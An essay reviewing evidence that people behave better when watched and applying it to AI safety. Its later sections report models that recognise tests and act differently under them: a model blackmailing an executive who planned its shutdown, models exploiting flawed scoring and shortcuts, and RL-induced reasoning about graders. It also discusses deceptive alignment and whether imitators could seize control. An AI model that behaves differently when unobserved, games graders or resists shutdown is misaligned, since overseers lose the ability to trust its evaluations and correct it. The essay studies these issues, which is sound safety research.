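Participants in laboratory tax games often evade more tax right after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues found that it happens mostly because participants misjudge the chance of another audit. Evasion caused by this mistake should fade once people realise it, whereas evasion caused by crowding out should last.

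The clearest case of what happens when monitoring stops comes from hospitals. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that used radio tags to track whether staff cleaned their hands. Compliance rose a great deal, then slowly declined. In the units that later switched the system off, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began.

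Crowding out fits the fall in compliance below its old level better than fear alone, which would have returned compliance to that level, or habit, which would have kept it higher. But the hospitals chose which units would stop monitoring, so managers who had lost interest in hand hygiene may have dropped the system and stopped encouraging staff at the same time. Staff may also have concluded that hygiene no longer mattered. In any of these cases, people's behavior after monitoring ends is a poor guide to how they would have behaved if nobody had ever monitored them.

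## Do people behave differently because they know they are being studied?

To study how people behave, researchers usually have to watch them or keep a record, so they are monitors too. If people change their behaviour in response, the record shows how they act in front of researchers rather than how they normally act. This is the Hawthorne effect, which Nettle cited to explain why pictures of eyes might add little in a laboratory. It could distort any record of people at work, including records used to train AI systems.

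### The lighting experiments

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the artificial light in three departments where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded their output. Textbooks later reported that output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. The usual explanation was that the women were responding to the attention.

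Most scholars thought the figures from the lighting experiments no longer existed, and nobody had analysed them properly. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output jumped on the days when the light changed, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the light stayed the same. The engineers made every change on a Monday, because the factory closed on Sundays, and Monday's output was always being compared with Saturday's, when the women produced very little.

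In the first year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, which roughly fits the textbook account. In the second round, the engineers changed the light in only one department, but output rose in all three. It fell in all three the following summer, so the summer drop was probably seasonal.

Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List allowed for month-to-month changes within each department. The women also responded slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light changed output by less than 1%. In the version published in 2011, Levitt and List call the famous pattern "entirely fictional", though they don't rule out a subtler effect.

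The factory data were poorly suited to detecting the effect in any case, because they cover only periods when somebody was recording output and can't show how the women worked at other times.

### Why there is no standard correction

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) looked for a single figure for how much being studied changes behaviour, which researchers could use to correct their results. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covered 19 studies designed to measure this change, nearly all of them in health research. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of some effect.

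In eight studies where people were observed or knew that researchers were studying them, the combined odds ratio was 1.21. At that ratio, if half of people would otherwise do something, about 55% would do it when studied. In six studies where people only answered questions about their behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.07. Questions may affect behaviour differently, since a patient who fills in a form about a cancer test may be thinking about the test for the first time.

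McCambridge and colleagues put little weight on these averages because the studies differed so much. They concluded that taking part in research can change what people do, but that little is known about how much, when or why. Most of the effects they found were short-term. Only two studies found any beyond six months, and both relied on self-reports.

A controlled trial can miss the effect completely, because the people in both groups know they are in one. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets that encouraged flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups while public health data showed a decline, so the researchers suspected that the trial itself had changed behaviour. To detect such a change, researchers need a record of people who don't know about the study, or of the same people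 when the observer is away.

### Washing hands in front of an auditor

Many hospitals send auditors to the wards to count how often staff clean their hands, and some also have electronic systems that keep counting after the auditor leaves. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) used both over eight months in two organ-transplant wards. Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways within an auditor's sight as when no auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditor arrived, so auditors probably hadn't just chosen busy times.

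If hand cleaning was called for equally often with and without an auditor, a threefold increase means that unwatched staff cleaned their hands at most a third of the times they should have, since the watched rate can't exceed 100%. But some of the increase may have come from staff choosing to clean their hands where the auditor could see them. A nurse who usually cleans her hands in a patient's room might do it in the hallway instead when an auditor is standing there.

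*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports the share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. With a human observer present, the share was 70.6% by an electronic system's count and 64.7% by the observer's. With no observer, an improved version of the system recorded 40.3%, based on more than 26,000 occasions. The electronic counts give an odds ratio of about 3.6, far higher than the average of 1.21 in McCambridge and colleagues' review.

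The figure without an observer covers the whole day, so it may be lower partly because staff are less careful at night. But the electronic counter was still running, and staff who knew about it may have cleaned their hands more often than they would have without it.

The size of an observer effect also depends on whether we count good acts or lapses. In São Paulo, the observer's presence raised hand-cleaning by three-quarters and halved the lapses, from 60% to 29%. If compliance had instead risen from 95% to 98%, good acts would have increased by only 3% but lapses would have fallen by 60%. When compliance is already high, a small increase can therefore mean a large drop in misconduct.

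Staff may also notice an observer who is trying to be discreet. In the trial reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs on Health Care Worker Hand Hygiene Adherence*, observers had a cover story. They also stayed for at most 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that staff tend to clean their hands more after an observer has been on the ward for about that long.

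*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect lasted for a limited time and was weaker in parts of the ward further from the auditor. Training doesn't seem to remove it. In a newer study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring and improving adherence*, an intensive care unit gave staff extra training, reminders and feedback beforehand, but ten observation periods over five weeks were still enough for a statistically significant result.

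### Doctors who return to their usual habits

Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu measured how quickly an observer's influence fades among doctors and other clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. When a research team sat in on consultations, the quality of care fell markedly from one patient to the next. This could have meant that the clinicians were getting tired, or that they were returning to normal after making a special effort at first.

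In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) also interviewed patients who had seen the clinician before the research team arrived. By these patients' accounts, quality had been steady, then rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived. Tiredness can't explain a sudden rise, so the later fall in quality was probably a return to normal. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, says the research covered 39 health facilities. Quality quickly returned to about its level without a research team, and it did not change significantly among doctors who were not observed.

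The clinicians gave better care as soon as an observer sat down, too soon for them to have learned anything new, so they already knew how to do so and had not been doing it. A short inspection would therefore have overestimated their usual care, because it would have measured what they were able to do.

The observers were also fellow doctors, who could recognise poor care and whose opinion the clinicians probably valued. A less expert observer might have had less influence.

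### Card dealers in the laboratory and at their stalls

Laboratory experiments on generosity raise the same problem. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reports that in a standard dictator game, 60% to 80% of people give something away, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. To reduce the influence of observation, Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s used double-blind games, in which even the experimenter can't link a choice to a person. List also cites a 2002 experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which players were fully anonymous and had earned the money first. More than 95% gave nothing.

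We can't attribute all of this change to anonymity, because people may feel entitled to keep money they have earned even when others are watching. Giving also falls sharply when players can take money from the other person, even though they are observed just as closely as before. Generosity in the laboratory therefore depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice as well as on who can see it.

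An experiment with sports-card dealers comes closer to isolating the effect of observation. Collectors pay much more for a card in perfect condition, but untrained buyers can't easily judge condition. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2005) sent buyers to ask dealers for a particular baseball card, offering either $20 for a grade 9 copy or $65 for a grade 10 copy, the highest grade. Thirty dealers received these offers in a room next to a card show and knew they were in an experiment. Fifty received them at their own stalls and did not know they were being studied. List then had every card professionally graded and estimated what it was worth.

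| Buyer's offer | Average card in the experiment | Average card at the stalls |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for a grade 9 | Grade 8.1, worth about $20 | Grade 7.1, worth about $8 |
| $65 for a grade 10 | Grade 9.1, worth about $41 | Grade 8.2, worth about $20 |

Dealers who knew about the experiment supplied cards worth more than twice as much for the same money. Those who promised a specific grade always delivered it, although few made such promises.

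At the stalls, dealers' behavior depended on whether they had a reputation to protect. Local dealers, who worked regularly in the area, gave better cards to buyers who offered more, while visiting dealers did not give significantly better ones. Local dealers also kept their promises about quality about 47% of the time (18 of 38 cases), compared with about 9% for visitors. These figures include some later purchases of tickets. In the experiment, local and visiting dealers had behaved alike.

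Reputation restrained dealers only when buyers could check what they had bought. List's buyers also bought tickets and ticket stubs from famous baseball games. Before 2003, no company graded tickets, and when dealers made claims about a ticket's quality, the ticket fell short in 18 of 22 cases for local dealers and 10 of 14 for visiting dealers. In April 2003, the main grading company announced that it would soon grade tickets. Local dealers then began to give better tickets to buyers who offered more, but visiting dealers did not.

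The local dealers changed before the company released its criteria in June, so they were more likely responding to the prospect that a buyer could prove they had lied than learning from the company how to judge a ticket. The samples are small, but this is unusually direct evidence that people's honesty depends on whether others can later trace a deception to them.

List's 2026 paper helps show what the comparison between the room and the stalls measures. He divides the gap between a laboratory result and the result in ordinary life into four parts:

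$$\tau_{\text{lab}} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

Here *τ* is the effect the experimenter is measuring. The gap can come from studying a different kind of person (Δ*S*), an artificial setting (Δ*E*), awareness of being studied (Δ*A*), or people choosing whether to take part (Δ*P*). The formula is about treatment effects, but the same four differences can also change how people behave in general.

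Both groups in the card study were dealers at the same kind of show, selling the same card face to face at the same prices, so the first two differences were small. The other two differences remain. Dealers who agreed to take part may have been more honest than those who refused, though they would have had to be much more honest to explain the whole gap. They also knew that the experimenter could check the quality of every card.

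### How far laboratory results generalise

Levitt and List concluded from evidence like this that many laboratory findings might not apply to real markets. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises a 2010 reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who argued that the differences between laboratory and field affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest. Camerer saw no evidence that experiments fail to generalise when researchers design them to resemble a particular outside setting. He also argued that many experiments test general principles and so don't need to predict behaviour in any one place.

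List's room closely resembled a card stall, and the results partly support Camerer. In both places, an offer of $65 brought a card about one grade better than an offer of $20. An experimenter using only the room would have been right, on average, about whether higher offers bring better cards, but wrong by a full grade about how good the cards usually are.

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute disappears once we separate the direction of an effect from its size. An effect found in the laboratory keeps its direction elsewhere unless something there reverses it, but it is much less likely to keep its size, which would have to be unaffected by everything else that differs between the settings. Levitt and List agree that the direction probably generalises.

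This agreement doesn't settle how often people misbehave when nobody is watching. Camerer also notes that experimenters can make most features of a laboratory more like the outside world, but that observation is an exception because research-ethics rules usually require that participants know about it.

### When the difference is large

Observers have less influence when people hardly notice them. In *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, researchers interviewed patients as they left instead of sitting in on consultations. They compared routine records of 19,579 consultations on days with and without interviews. On interview days, staff had 11% higher odds of recording a malaria test result and 17% lower odds of prescribing malaria drugs despite a negative test, but neither difference was statistically significant. Staff also recorded about two more consultations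 on those days, which may mean only that they filled in the register more carefully.

The Hawthorne effect is also larger when compliance is low to begin with, complying is easy, and there are many chances to observe it, according to the expert review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*. Hand-cleaning on a busy ward fits this description, which may be why it increased so much more than most of the behaviour in McCambridge and colleagues' review.

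Whether the effect fades probably depends on the consequences of being observed. Researchers visited the Tanzanian clinicians to study them, and the clinicians soon went back to their usual habits. In the restaurants that installed theft-detection software, managers received a new report each week, and theft was still falling in the third month. People may also forget an observer during routine work but remember the observer when they are about to do something they know is wrong. If so, a long recording would capture careless omissions fairly accurately but still understate deliberate misconduct.

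The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. In List's model, a person chooses the action with the highest value of

$$(1-\psi)\,\pi + \psi M$$

where *π* is the money gained, *M* is the moral and social value of the action, and *ψ* is the weight the person gives to *M*. Knowing that one is being studied raises *ψ*. Suppose a dealer can gain 10 by cheating and values honesty at 20. The dealer will be honest if *ψ* is above one-third. If *ψ* is 0.2 at the stall and 0.4 in an experiment, the same dealer cheats customers but treats the experimenter honestly.

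If cheating brings only 2, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and the dealer is honest in both places. If it brings 100, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and the dealer cheats in both. In this example, being studied makes the most difference when the temptation is moderate. But the model leaves out punishment. An observer who could have the dealer prosecuted might still prevent a large fraud that concern for morality and reputation would not, and watched and unwatched behaviour would then still differ greatly at high stakes.

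## Would an unwatched person in an AI system's position do more harm than the records show?

The people who produce demonstration data usually know that someone is recording them, much as List's card dealers knew about the experiment in the room beside the show. That is the starting point of an argument that the records make people look safer than they are:

1. The people whose work becomes demonstration data usually know that someone records it and may review it.
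2. People commit less misconduct when they believe that others may find out.
3. An AI system may have more access than those people had, work faster and affect more people, with less effective checks on what it does.
4. So a person in the system's position, with nobody watching, would do more harm than the records show.

The conclusion is about a person. Whether a system trained on the records would also do more harm depends on how developers use them.

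The claim that observation suppresses misconduct has the most evidence. Danish taxpayers hid a far larger share of the income that nobody else reported, and hospital employees kept opening patients' files unless they were notified by email that someone had noticed. But body cameras made no measurable difference to how police in Washington behaved. The effect varies widely with the setting, and none of the studies described so far measured it in people with anything like an AI system's access.

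The claim about the system's position combines greater access and speed with weaker checks. Greater access and speed make each lapse more harmful, even if lapses are no more common. A support worker who snoops can read one customer's account at a time, while a system with the same permissions might read a million overnight. Weaker checks would make lapses more common. The records would understate the harm added by access and speed even if the demonstrators had never known about the recording, because access and speed have nothing to do with observation.

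Checks on AI systems are not obviously weaker. Software can store every command a system runs, and developers can have other models read the logs, which is more scrutiny than most employees get. But a system may work too fast for anyone to step in, produce more than anyone can review, or do something the reviewer doesn't understand. The chance of detection is then low even though the recording is complete, as may be the case with police footage. Where developers review the logs well, a person in the system's position would face closer monitoring than the demonstrators did, and this part of the argument would fail.

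The amount of harm also depends on what the imagined person has to lose. An employee given the system's access would still have a job and a reputation, and could still go to prison. Without those risks, little would restrain the person except their own standards. These two people could do very different amounts of harm, and those who make the argument usually don't specify which one they mean.

### How developers collect demonstrations

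Paid demonstrators know they are being recorded, because their job is to produce the recorded work. Developers hire contractors, including lawyers, doctors and programmers, to write example answers or do tasks from their own field. Reviewers typically check the results, and contractors who do poor work may lose the job. To train agents (AI systems that operate a computer instead of only answering questions), annotators run software that captures their screen, mouse and keyboard while they complete a task. OpenCUA, an open-source project from 2025, collected demonstrations this way on three operating systems and in more than 200 applications and websites.

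These recordings may make people look better behaved than they are for reasons that have little to do with observation. An annotator filling in a practice spreadsheet has no access to customers' money, so a spotless record may show only that there was nothing to steal, just as high tax compliance on wages in Denmark did not show that wage earners were honest. Developers also filter the data. If an annotator did something harmful, a reviewer would probably reject the recording, and the remaining records would understate how often annotators do harm.

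Ordinary work produces logs such as emails, support tickets and the history of changes to a program. Employees may know that the company keeps these logs but rarely think about it, and the hospital trial suggests that a log does little to restrain people who believe nobody reads it. Workplace logs therefore probably capture everyday carelessness better than paid demonstrations do. They are less reliable on deliberate misconduct, because someone who plans to steal from an employer is unlikely to record it there. The Enron emails are a rare case of training data written by people who did not expect strangers to read it. American regulators published them after the energy company collapsed, and AI researchers have since trained models on them.

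People's conversations with AI systems are another large source of everyday records. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gathered 333 such records to study how well models recognise tests. Most of its agent sessions came from DataClaw, a collection of coding sessions from users' own projects. In some of these sessions, the agent had deleted data or taken unauthorised actions. But the person mostly gives instructions and the AI does the work, so the sessions are weak evidence of how a person would behave in the AI's position.

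Language models also learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote anonymously or under false names. These writers have little reputation to lose, and some of them insult strangers, boast about cheating or explain how they got away with it. This text is less restrained than an annotator's work, but it isn't a record of what unwatched people do, because people wrote it for an audience and may have exaggerated or invented things. A developer who treated the worst of it as a sample of private behaviour could easily overstate the harm that a typical person would do.

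### What a well-behaved record teaches

The main objection to the argument is that a system that copies good behaviour behaves well, whatever its demonstrators would have done in private. Suppose support workers who know they are being recorded open a customer's account without a reason in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, but would do so in 1 of every 100 if nobody could find out. A system that copies the recorded shifts will snoop in about 1 of every 1,000 shifts, even at night and on holidays, because its training data doesn't reflect the higher rate.

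On this view, observation improves the data. The workers hold back partly because they fear dismissal, but the system can copy their restraint without the fear. A developer should therefore want demonstrators to work under close supervision. The objection seems right for a system that only copies such records, in situations like those in the records.

The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 matters again in three cases:

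- **The system learns a condition.** It picks up, from these or other data, the rule that people behave well when someone is watching, and it applies the rule to itself.
- **The target is a hypothetical person.** Its designers ask it to do what a human would do in its position, and an honest answer for an unwatched worker is 1 in 100.
- **The records serve as a safety estimate.** Someone uses them to decide how far to trust a person, or a system that resembles one, with the same access.

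A system could not learn from annotators' recordings alone that people behave differently when unobserved, because everyone in the recordings is observed. It would need examples of both observed and unobserved behavior. A language model has plenty, since news reports, court records, novels and anonymous posts all describe people who behave one way in public and another in private. The more accurately a model imitates people, the more closely it should reproduce this difference. It would then act like a supervised worker whenever the situation looked supervised, as it would in most safety tests.

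### Models that recognise a test

This would be a practical problem only if models could tell a test from real use and behaved differently as a result.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had nine leading models sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into the two groups. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to Li and colleagues, who built on this work. When Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

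Some of what the models detect may have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, and all the judges rated Claude's as most like real use. The study also asked each model directly whether a transcript came from a test, so it didn't measure how often models consider this unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead. In all six models it covers, a simple classifier trained on that activity could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

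The best-known evidence that models also act differently when they think a situation is real comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. The researchers had models handle email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

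That is a difference of more than eight times, but the researchers didn't control whether the model called the scenario real, so something else about a run could have led it both to do so and to attempt blackmail. Experiments that change the model's internal activity come closer to showing cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with tests or fakery. When it suppressed the one for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence of an effect, but it doesn't reliably measure the effect's size, because suppressing such a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

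Developers have begun to distrust their own test results for this reason. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Haiku 4.5 omits the full results from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

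The newest models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that read the model's internal activity. They judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A model that thinks it is in a test might refuse a harmful request, or it might take a risk because it believes nobody can get hurt. In its written principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether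 or not it thinks anyone is observing it.

In a small experiment, Mythos 5.2's sibling, Claude Fable 5.2, took a shortcut less often when told that its behaviour was being measured. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a programming environment that offered a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also compares the models in only one environment, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

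Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them. It may therefore have done well on the benchmark because the traps were easy to recognise.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which never tried to use an illegitimate shortcut that OpenAI had planted in a set of hard security problems. An earlier model, Sol, tried to use it most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is weak evidence of good character, because the set-up was contrived and Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that seeing no failures doesn't establish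 that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh this result alongside the findings on test awareness.

Being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a true description of what the test measured raised its score and a false one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

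This may also explain why one sentence had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. People also adjust their answers when they know their audience's views, as in the experiments where participants gave more liberal answers to a liberal. In both cases, conduct depends on what the subject thinks the observer wants, and a wrong guess can make it worse.

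One way to make tests look more like real use is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recent user conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue from the same opening. The model should then find fewer signs of a test, at least in situations that users have already brought to an earlier model.

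### Where the habit comes from

None of these results shows that models learned from copying people to behave differently when tested. The similarity to a waiter who stops stealing when the manager starts to receive reports suggests they may have, but training can produce the same habit in at least one other way.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model that reasons about what the grader is looking for will often score better, so this training can produce attention to graders without any human examples of it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies this kind of reasoning. OpenAI takes the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using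 knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Li and colleagues cite the paper as finding that such reasoning arose in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities.

The timing in another model also suggests that later training matters. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases at one stage of its training and 80% by the end. If the habit came entirely from human text, it should have been about as strong at the earlier stage as at the end. But later training could have amplified something first learned from human text. A model may need training on text about exams, inspections and people who behave well when inspectors are present before it can identify a possible test.

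Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about AI tests, including research papers and the transcripts of earlier models. A model that learned from these to act like an AI being tested would be copying descriptions of machines rather than the behaviour of watched people. To show that the behaviour of watched people is the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on records of watched people and others on records of unwatched people, and compare them. The studies above did not make this comparison. They show that a model can behave differently under test than elsewhere, which is a reason to take the learned condition seriously, but they don't establish what causes the difference.

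### A person who exists only as a prediction

When designers define the target as what a human would do in the system's position, observation matters even if the system has no habits of its own. No human has held that position, so the system has to extrapolate from records of people who held other positions under other checks.

A quantilizer draws actions from a base distribution, so someone has to say where that distribution comes from. If it comes from a model that is nearly certain what a particular person will do, almost all the probability falls on a single action, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose between. One suggested remedy is to vary the circumstances slightly, such as the order of the options or what the person was thinking about just before, and collect the different choices that result.

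But whether the person thinks anyone will check is also a circumstance, and for some kinds of act it probably matters much more than the order of a list. In the support worker example, a designer who leaves it unspecified could get a distribution in which the probability of snooping is anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. The designer can instead ask for a person who believes that an auditor will read everything. That seems safer, and it gives up nothing an employer would want, but it works only if the model has learned how such a person behaves with powers that no audited person has had.

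Mathematical guarantees for imitation also depend on the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) bounds the chance of a dangerous event based on how likely it would have been with the demonstrator in charge throughout, so the result is reassuring only if the demonstrator is safe.

### Would a good imitator seize control?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) that a system that imitates people is very unlikely to cause the most extreme harm, taking over the world. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitator on both counts, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

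Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers arguments that an imitator might fail to imitate. Several of these arguments assume that some part of the system would pursue its own goals. For example, a system must be able to compute plans to predict people who make them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that this ability is itself dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system can compute a plan without carrying it out. It may work out which emails a person would send to get a computer built, but the computer won't be built unless someone sends them.

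David Krueger has argued that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a system might learn the first by mistake. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal. A rule that describes human behaviour in most situations and ruthless optimisation in a few would be needlessly complicated.

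The same reasoning supports the objection that a system trained on good behaviour behaves well. If everyone in the data refrains from misconduct, a rule with an exception for unwatched moments is more complicated than one without it and predicts the data no better. But if the data include people who misbehave in private, the exception makes predictions more accurate, and a good predictor should learn it.

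Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, an idea from Hubinger and colleagues that is the closest parallel to good behaviour under observation. In this scenario, part of the system has its own goal. It imitates people faithfully during training so that training will leave it unchanged, then acts on the goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would form beliefs about a world that continues after the current training step. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They consider this job so simple that training should replace the approving part with something simpler. They admit that this second reply depends on how developers build the network and is not conclusive.

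The models that now distinguish tests from real use don't refute this, because they are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as agents that developers train by reinforcement learning while keeping them close to a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term far more dangerous than imitators, and want regulators to treat the two differently. A system that keeps learning after its release may not stay a pure imitator either, because it may learn from something other than people. A system with no hidden goal could also copy how people behave when unwatched, and the rebuttal of deceptive alignment doesn't cover that case.

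Matthew Barnett criticized the simple argument when Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett agrees that imitation is probably safe, but thinks Cohen and Hutter give the wrong reason. He argues that no human has taken control of humanity because none has ever been able to, so we can't tell how many would have liked to, and we have no data on what people do with such power. He thinks imitators are safe only because they are unlikely to become that powerful, and that relying on a system's weakness is not a sound long-term strategy.

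A defender of the paper answered that few people seek the means to such power. Someone who suddenly received $10 million would probably invest it and enjoy life rather than take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. A faithful imitator would share this lack of interest, so it would never get close to being able to take over. People also usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would be imitating them badly. There would also be many imitators, and new technology tends to spread, so one imitator would be unlikely to overpower all the others.

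Barnett replied that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it any faster. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent, given the ability to do it and no penalty afterwards. That is a guess, but it is hard to dismiss because a large minority of people in the die-roll experiments lied for a few dollars when nobody could catch them. He also pointed out that the many competing imitators make each other safe by limiting each other's power, which is the same explanation he gave for why people gain power gradually.

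Barnett is right about the historical half of the argument. Everyone who has sought power did so among rivals, courts and armies that could stop or punish them, so history is a record of people under heavy constraint. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, raises a similar concern that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

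His objection is much weaker against the claim that hardly anyone would choose extinction. The defender noted that extinction would kill a person's own family and friends and leave nobody to admire the winner. Barnett is also fairly confident that hardly anyone would choose it, although he stresses that this is an extrapolation. But a person can seize control and keep everyone alive, as dictators generally try to do, and Cohen and Hutter's second point doesn't rule out an imitator doing the same. Their argument also doesn't cover ordinary misconduct. An imitator that embezzled as often as the average accountant would not threaten human survival, but it could still do a great deal of harm across millions of accounts.

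### Records as a measure of trust

Even if nobody trains a system on the records, people may use them to judge how safe a human is. This can make a company too wary of an AI system or too trusting of it. Suppose a company finds that an AI system opens accounts without a reason in 5 of every 1,000 shifts, and rejects it because its recorded workers do so in only 1. If the same workers would do so in 10 of every 1,000 shifts when unwatched, and the job is unsupervised, the company has rejected the safer option. Now suppose the company hasn't measured the system's behavior and assumes that a machine built to act like its staff will be as safe as the records suggest. If the system has learned how the staff act when unwatched, it will do ten times as much harm as the company expects.

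The same problem arises with people who might one day direct very powerful AI systems that obey them. They have so far acted under the constraints of laws, elections, boards and newspapers, so a record of good behaviour may be a poor guide to how they would act without those constraints.

Some more hopeful writers on AI safety argue that past rulers did so much harm largely because they were greedy for scarce resources, badly informed, and in constant danger of being overthrown and killed. They think a person with secure power, honest advice and unlimited wealth would have few reasons to hurt anyone, and that even slight goodwill would be enough for that person to improve other people's lives, since it would take almost no sacrifice. Critics reply that comfort may make people complacent instead of kind, that a ruler safe from violence would still crave admiration, and that cruel people are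 more common among those who compete for power than in the general population.

Evidence on monitoring can't settle this disagreement. Many participants in the die-roll experiments were honest even when lying would have earned them more money, but they then returned to lives in which other people could hold them accountable for nearly everything else.

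## How large could the understatement be, and can it be measured?

If a system ends up acting as an unwatched person would, the danger depends on how much more harm that person does than the records show. The understatement ratio expresses this as the rate of harmful acts by unwatched people divided by the rate in records of watched people doing the same task. For the support workers in the earlier example, the ratio is 10.

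Even without a measured ratio, we can work out how much an error of a given size would weaken the guarantees that some AI designs offer.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for a base distribution that comes from human demonstrations. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a demonstrator takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of *q* among the demonstrators. It discards everything else, so the remaining probabilities have to grow by a factor of 1/*q* to add up to 1. Therefore

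$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

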